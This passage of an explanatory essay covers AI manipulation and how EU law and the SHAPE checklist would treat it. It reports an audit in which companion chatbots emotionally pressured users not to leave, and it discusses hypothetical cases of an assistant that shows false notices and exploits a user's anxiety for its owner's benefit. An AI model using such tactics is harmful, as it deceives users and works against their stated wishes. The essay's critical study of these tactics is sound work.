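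On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Companions told users they were leaving too soon, claimed to need them, or hinted at something interesting they would miss. Some described grabbing the user to stop them from leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no paid extras at the time, produced no such replies.

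The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or one of the manipulative replies. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after the ordinary farewell, 98 seconds if the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, and 42 seconds if it pleaded that it existed only for them. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

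This is stronger evidence of manipulation than a change of opinion, because the replies worked against what users had just said they wanted to do. Many of the replies were also open, since a user can see that a companion is begging her not to leave. These cases count against Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that manipulation probably has to be covert. But an extra minute of chat is a small loss, and the participants knew they were in a study. The results don't show that such replies keep real users talking for hours or make them dependent.

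The audit also doesn't show where the replies came from. A company might have written instructions to keep users talking, or training might have rewarded longer conversations. The model might have copied clingy lovers from fiction. On some of these apps, users create characters for others to talk to, and they may prefer dramatic ones. Each explanation would divide the blame differently. But now that researchers have published the results, a company that leaves these replies in place can no longer say it doesn't know about them.

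### Power over many people

Some philosophers think the main wrong is instead the power that companies and governments gain over people who depend on their systems. John Danaher, who calls government by algorithm "algocracy", argued in 2016 that if public bodies rely on algorithms citizens can't understand, even their good decisions may lose legitimacy. In later work on freedom, he draws on Tom O'Shea's idea of "micro-domination", in which many small decisions are each too minor for a person to challenge but together have a large effect on her life. Nadia is unlikely to sue over the order of a list, but similar lists may determine what she reads, what jobs she hears about and what she pays for insurance.

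Ugur Aytac applies the republican idea of domination to social media. He argues that platforms dominate citizens because they can interfere at will with how people take part in public debate. On this view, the complaint about Facebook's 2012 experiment is that Facebook could alter hundreds of thousands of people's feeds without asking them, a power it also had when it ran no experiment. The complaint applies regardless of how much the experiment changed anyone's mood.

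Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about persuasive AI. If both sides in an election had equally good systems, neither would have an advantage, but the companies that built them could still decide which positions the systems would argue for and how well. That would give these companies power over the election even if they never used it.

This explains a danger that we would miss if we judged messages one at a time, but it can't replace an account of wrongful influence. The assistant's owner has the same power over Nadia when the program gives her a useful fact in case A as when it shows her a false notice in case E, so his power alone can't explain why the false notice gives her an additional complaint.

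Defenders of digital platforms can also reply that power over many people can be kept in check. Republicans accept a government's power to tax if citizens control how it uses that power, so they should be able to accept a recommender system under similar conditions. Aytac himself has proposed that boards of ordinary citizens help govern the algorithms of large platforms. If outsiders could inspect Nadia's assistant and force its owner to correct it, the owner would have less power to do as he liked, even if the program reached just as many people.

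The reply is right in principle, but it depends on checks that work. Carroll and colleagues note that most platforms keep their recommender systems secret and have little reason to help researchers whose findings might embarrass them. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023, it left out the trained models, which an auditor would need most. Competition is another check, since customers can leave a company they distrust. It would work fairly well for an insurance assistant with honest rivals, but less well for a social network, because someone who leaves may lose touch with friends who stay.

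Systems without intentions also raise a problem for republicans. Domination is usually subjection to somebody's will, and a program may have none. Normally, the company's will is enough, because the company can change the program or switch it off. Even if the company can't predict what the program will show Nadia next, she is still subject to its will, because it chose to expose her to an unpredictable program, profits from doing so and can stop whenever it likes. This makes the program different from bad weather, which can harm her but can't dominate her.

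## How laws and AI developers draw the line

Courts and regulators have to act before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. The European Union has banned deceptive designs on online platforms and manipulative AI systems that cause serious harm, and it may soon extend the ban on deceptive designs to almost every business that sells to consumers online. Each rule is in effect a definition of wrongful influence, and each would treat Nadia's assistant differently.

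### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on the article that month. They are not binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, points out, but they explain the ban in detail. Article 5(1)(a), which deals with manipulation, applies only if four conditions all hold:

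- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently from how they otherwise would have.
- The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

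The Act doesn't define the three techniques, so the Commission does. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, like the notice in case E. Only subliminal techniques have to be hidden. The Commission says the ban also covers people who know a system is trying to influence them but can't resist it, so a companion app that openly begs a user not to leave could be using a manipulative technique.

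The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, interprets "purposefully" to include manipulative techniques that a system learned in training and no human intended, even though the word seems to require an intention. However, the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. This is close to the view that the assistant's owner wrongs Nadia if he carelessly lets his program mislead her, but not if it misleads her in a way nobody could have foreseen.

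The third condition draws on EU consumer law. Regulators needn't prove that a technique changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to. They usually ask how it would affect an average member of the group the system targets. In consumer law, the average person is reasonably well informed and observant, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may still impair their decisions. If a system tailors its influence to one person, regulators can consider that person instead. This would matter in case F if most customers would ignore the hospital stories but Nadia would not.

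The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person has to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. In case C, Nadia doesn't understand all her options, because she has never heard of the best plan. Hardly anyone meets this standard in an ordinary shop, since few customers know how the layout affects what they buy. The legal test, however, is whether a technique made someone appreciably less able to make an informed decision, not whether the decision was fully informed.

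### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Regulators must show that the system distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. They don't have to show that it impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the people the ban protects may already find such decisions harder to make.

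This resembles Joel Rudinow's idea that manipulators play on a supposed weakness, but the law covers only weaknesses that come from belonging to one of the listed groups. In one of the Commission's examples, a system exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance. In another, a system charges poorer customers more for the same insurance cover. Loneliness isn't covered because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

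Nadia's anxiety in case F would probably fall under the second ban only if it amounted to a disability. If she is just worried about her health, regulators would have to rely on the first ban, even though the assistant chose the stories because of her anxiety. This limit makes the second ban easier to apply but leaves out many people whom an AI system could identify as easy to influence.

### Lawful persuasion

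Neither ban covers what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Its guidelines describe persuaders as being open about what they are doing, giving people relevant and accurate information, and leaving them able to assess it. Persuaders may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

Case F closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly detects people's emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission contrasts this with a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support. It also says that a language course may use subliminal techniques on people who have freely agreed to them after learning how the course works. The gambler who asked his sister to trick him had given similar consent.

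Another of the Commission's signs of persuasion is less helpful. The Commission says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. But a charity that truthfully describes a famine may persuade someone to give away money she would have enjoyed spending, without manipulating her. A conflict of interest is a good reason to look more closely at an influence, but it doesn't show that the influence is wrongful.

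The Commission also says practices are more likely to count as lawful persuasion if they comply with laws that protect transparency, fairness and autonomy. This makes the test partly moralised, like Nozick's definition of freedom. The test isn't circular, because data protection and consumer law have their own tests, but it doesn't help a legislator decide what those laws should require.

### What the harm threshold lets through

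The Commission describes a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Article 5 therefore permits a system to influence people without their awareness if it benefits them.

Article 5 uses a largely autonomy-based account of manipulation to identify suspicious techniques, but bans only those that are likely to do serious damage. This fits badly with the Commission's own explanation that the bans protect autonomy and dignity and prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools". Kantians would agree with that aim, but neither they nor anyone who thinks the flirting nurse wrongs her patient would excuse the chatbot just because its users become healthier.

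The threshold also lets through practices that cause small individual losses, even if they affect many people. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year. That averages about €23 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Regulators may consider the number of victims, but the guidelines also say that the effects on individuals must always be significant. So a false notice that took €23 from each of ten million customers would probably escape the ban, although it would cost them €230 million in total.

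For Nadia, the outcome would depend on which plan the assistant's false notice led her to buy, even though the lie would be the same in either case. If she paid slightly too much for a suitable plan, the harm would probably be too small. If she bought one that didn't cover her drug and ended up with bills she couldn't pay, the harm might well be significant.

Companies that breach Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large and the bans concern such serious wrongs, the Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. It adds that other laws still apply to influence that falls below Article 5's threshold, and that consumer law has no comparable requirement of significant harm. A company that complies with Article 5 may therefore still be breaking another law or wronging people.

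### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans dark patterns, even those that don't cause significant harm, but only on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. It excludes practices already covered by EU data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law against misleading and aggressive selling. That directive is more likely than Article 25 to apply to the owner of Nadia's assistant, since he is a business selling to a consumer.

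On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with rules that apply directly throughout the EU. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to approve it, so its wording may change. Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this wording comes from Article 25, but that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

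The word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating people are ways of distorting what they do. If so, the rule identifies wrongful influence mainly by its likely effect on a decision. This resembles Noggle's idea that manipulation works by causing mistakes, although he explains more fully what a mistake is.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act adds a list of designs that would always be illegal. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), these would include false claims that a product is running out, messages that shame people for their choices, and pre-ticked boxes. The Commission could add new designs to the list without Parliament passing another law. This would help against programs that test thousands of messages and find tactics nobody thought to ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing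 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, not just the digital ones.

For practices not on the list, the proposal keeps a general test of unfairness. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is unfair if it both falls short of "professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith. The test closely resembles Patricia Greenspan's view that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, in this case the one between buyer and seller.

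The word "honest" makes this test a moral one. Regulators ask what an honest trader would do, so a company can't defend manipulative marketing tactics by pointing out how common they are. This matters because, according to the Commission, more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain such tactics.

Some of the proposed rules would let people control an influence without anyone having to decide whether it is manipulative. Article 17(1), as described in Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), would let adults switch off features that encourage them to keep using a product, including features that simulate personal relationships. If an AI companion is designed to seem reluctant to say goodbye, users who find this hard to resist could turn it off, while those who enjoy it could keep it. This would apply Nora Ammann's idea that people should be able to stop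 an influence that might change them, but it too would help only those who notice the influence.

### A checklist for developers

AI developers can consider an influence before the public encounters it, and they may want to avoid wronging users in ways that no law forbids. The Google DeepMind researchers who tested Gemini, for example, looked for manipulative tactics as well as changed minds. SHAPE, the framework by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, covers a wider range of concerns. It presumes that an influence is acceptable unless it has some feature that makes it wrongful, and its name comes from five groups of such features:

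- Secrecy. The person doesn't fully know that someone intends to influence her, or how.
- Harm. The influence injures her or makes her worse off, for example by damaging her health or treating her unfairly.
- Agency. The influence removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, occurs without consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist.
- Privacy. Someone uses her personal information in a way that she had reason to think they wouldn't, or the influence is part of mass surveillance.
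- Exogeneity. The influence serves somebody else's interests rather than her own, or gives one group power over another.

The SHAPE framework distinguishes hidden aims from hidden methods, a distinction that a single question about hidden influence could miss. Social media users may know that a company wants to keep them watching, but not that its program does this by gradually showing them videos more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. The framework also includes concerns about privacy and power, which a regulator could overlook by considering only whether one message distorted one decision.

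None of these features proves that an influence is wrong. A salary is a conditional offer, surgeons injure patients to heal them, and people give up some agency when they follow a recipe. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that a robot physiotherapist might do good by concealing a stroke patient's true progress. SHAPE therefore fits Barnhill's advice to judge each influence by its specific features.

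This makes the checklist flexible, but a developer could use that flexibility to excuse almost anything. SHAPE doesn't assign weights to the concerns or set a limit on how many are acceptable. The owner of Nadia's assistant might admit that his preselected plan serves his own interests, then decide that its convenience makes up for this. His competitor could go through the same list and remove the preselection. The framework can help developers who want to treat users well, but binding rules are still needed for the others.

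### The rules applied to Nadia

The table shows how the AI Act, the proposed Digital Fairness Act and SHAPE would probably treat cases B to G. It assumes that the assistant is an AI system operating in the EU and claims to compare the whole market. A court might disagree with some of these verdicts, and the Digital Fairness Act may change before it becomes law.

| Case | AI Act, Article 5 | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Main concerns under SHAPE |
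|---|---|---|---|
| **B: preselected plan** | Probably allowed. The harm is usually too small. | Probably banned, like a pre-ticked box. | Secrecy about the commission; serves the owner's interests. |
| **C: missing plan** | Banned only if the omission misleads her and is likely to cause serious loss. | Probably banned, because it hides information she needs for her decision. | Secrecy; in effect removes an option. |
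| **D: ten steps to cancel** | Probably allowed, unless the steps are likely to trap her in a ruinous contract. | Probably banned, because digital contracts must be easy to cancel. | Attaches a cost in time and effort to leaving. |
| **E: false notice** | Banned only if the deception is likely to cause serious loss. | Banned as a false claim that puts pressure on her to buy. | Secrecy; bypasses reason; possible harm. |
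| **F: hospital stories** | Possibly banned, if the stories are likely to cause serious distress or loss. | Unclear. Regulators would have to show that the stories distort decisions and that an honest trader wouldn't use them. | Secrecy about the method; privacy; may bypass reason. |
| **G: changed wants** | Unclear. Regulators would have to identify a banned technique and a significant harm. | Unclear. Regulators would have to link months of influence to a distorted decision. | Lack of consent; secrecy; serves the owner's interests. |

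The proposed Act deals best with cases B, D and E because anyone can see a ticked box, count the steps or check a deadline. Case F is harder because the stories are true. The proposal recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, and regulators already accept that accurate information can mislead. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and left it out of the article on advertising. That article covers minors and the use of especially sensitive data, such as health data. It might therefore protect Nadia only if a guess that she is anxious counts as health data.

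Case G is difficult for both laws. Nadia decides differently than she would have without the assistant, but so does anyone who learns something or changes her mind, so the laws need evidence that something impaired her decision. If the assistant used false notices, regulators can point to those. If every item was true and only the selection changed her, regulators face the same problem as Enoch in finding something wrong with the process. SHAPE is more useful here because a developer can ask whether Nadia agreed to the process and whose interests it serves, without showing that any single purchase was a mistake.

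The Digital Fairness Act would apply only to traders, so a health ministry could preselect a plan without breaching it. The AI Act does apply to public authorities, but a plan chosen for Nadia's benefit is unlikely to cause significant harm. Citizens who object to official nudges on grounds of autonomy would therefore get little help from either law.

### Vague rules and honest persuasion

If organisations can't tell persuasion from manipulation, they may avoid some honest persuasion for fear of a fine. An insurer might stop telling customers what hospital treatment costs because a regulator could say the figures exploit customers' fears. A road safety campaign that uses an AI system to choose its films might leave out the graphic ones. People would lose information that could help them, and small organisations without specialist lawyers would probably be the most cautious.

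In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition could cover everything people call manipulation, and his own definitions are meant to capture only an important set of cases. He thinks we can define manipulation before deciding when it is wrong. He also observes that liars and deceivers are often thieves who take people's money, time or votes without their consent.

A legislature could start protecting people against manipulation by banning practices that clearly take something from them. One of Sunstein's examples is a hotel that advertises rooms for $200 a night and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Officials can ban that without deciding whether a father manipulates his adult son by reminding him of everything he did to raise him, another of Sunstein's examples. A definition can be good enough for law even if it doesn't settle the father's case, because few people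 want the law to intervene in family arguments.

The Commission's narrow reading of Article 5 and its statement that advertising is not manipulative in itself also reduce the risk to honest persuaders. But a ban limited to serious harm does not cover the therapy chatbot or the €23 losses. A list of banned designs avoids this trade-off for the practices it covers, because companies can check the list in advance and regulators don't have to prove that anyone suffered serious harm.

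The objection is much stronger for some influences than for others. Customers lose very little if a company removes a countdown it can't verify for fear of a fine, but if the same fear leads it to remove true stories about hospital bills, some customers may underestimate a real danger. Regulators therefore have good reason to be strict about false claims and obstructive designs, and to require more evidence before they punish someone for telling the truth in a frightening way.
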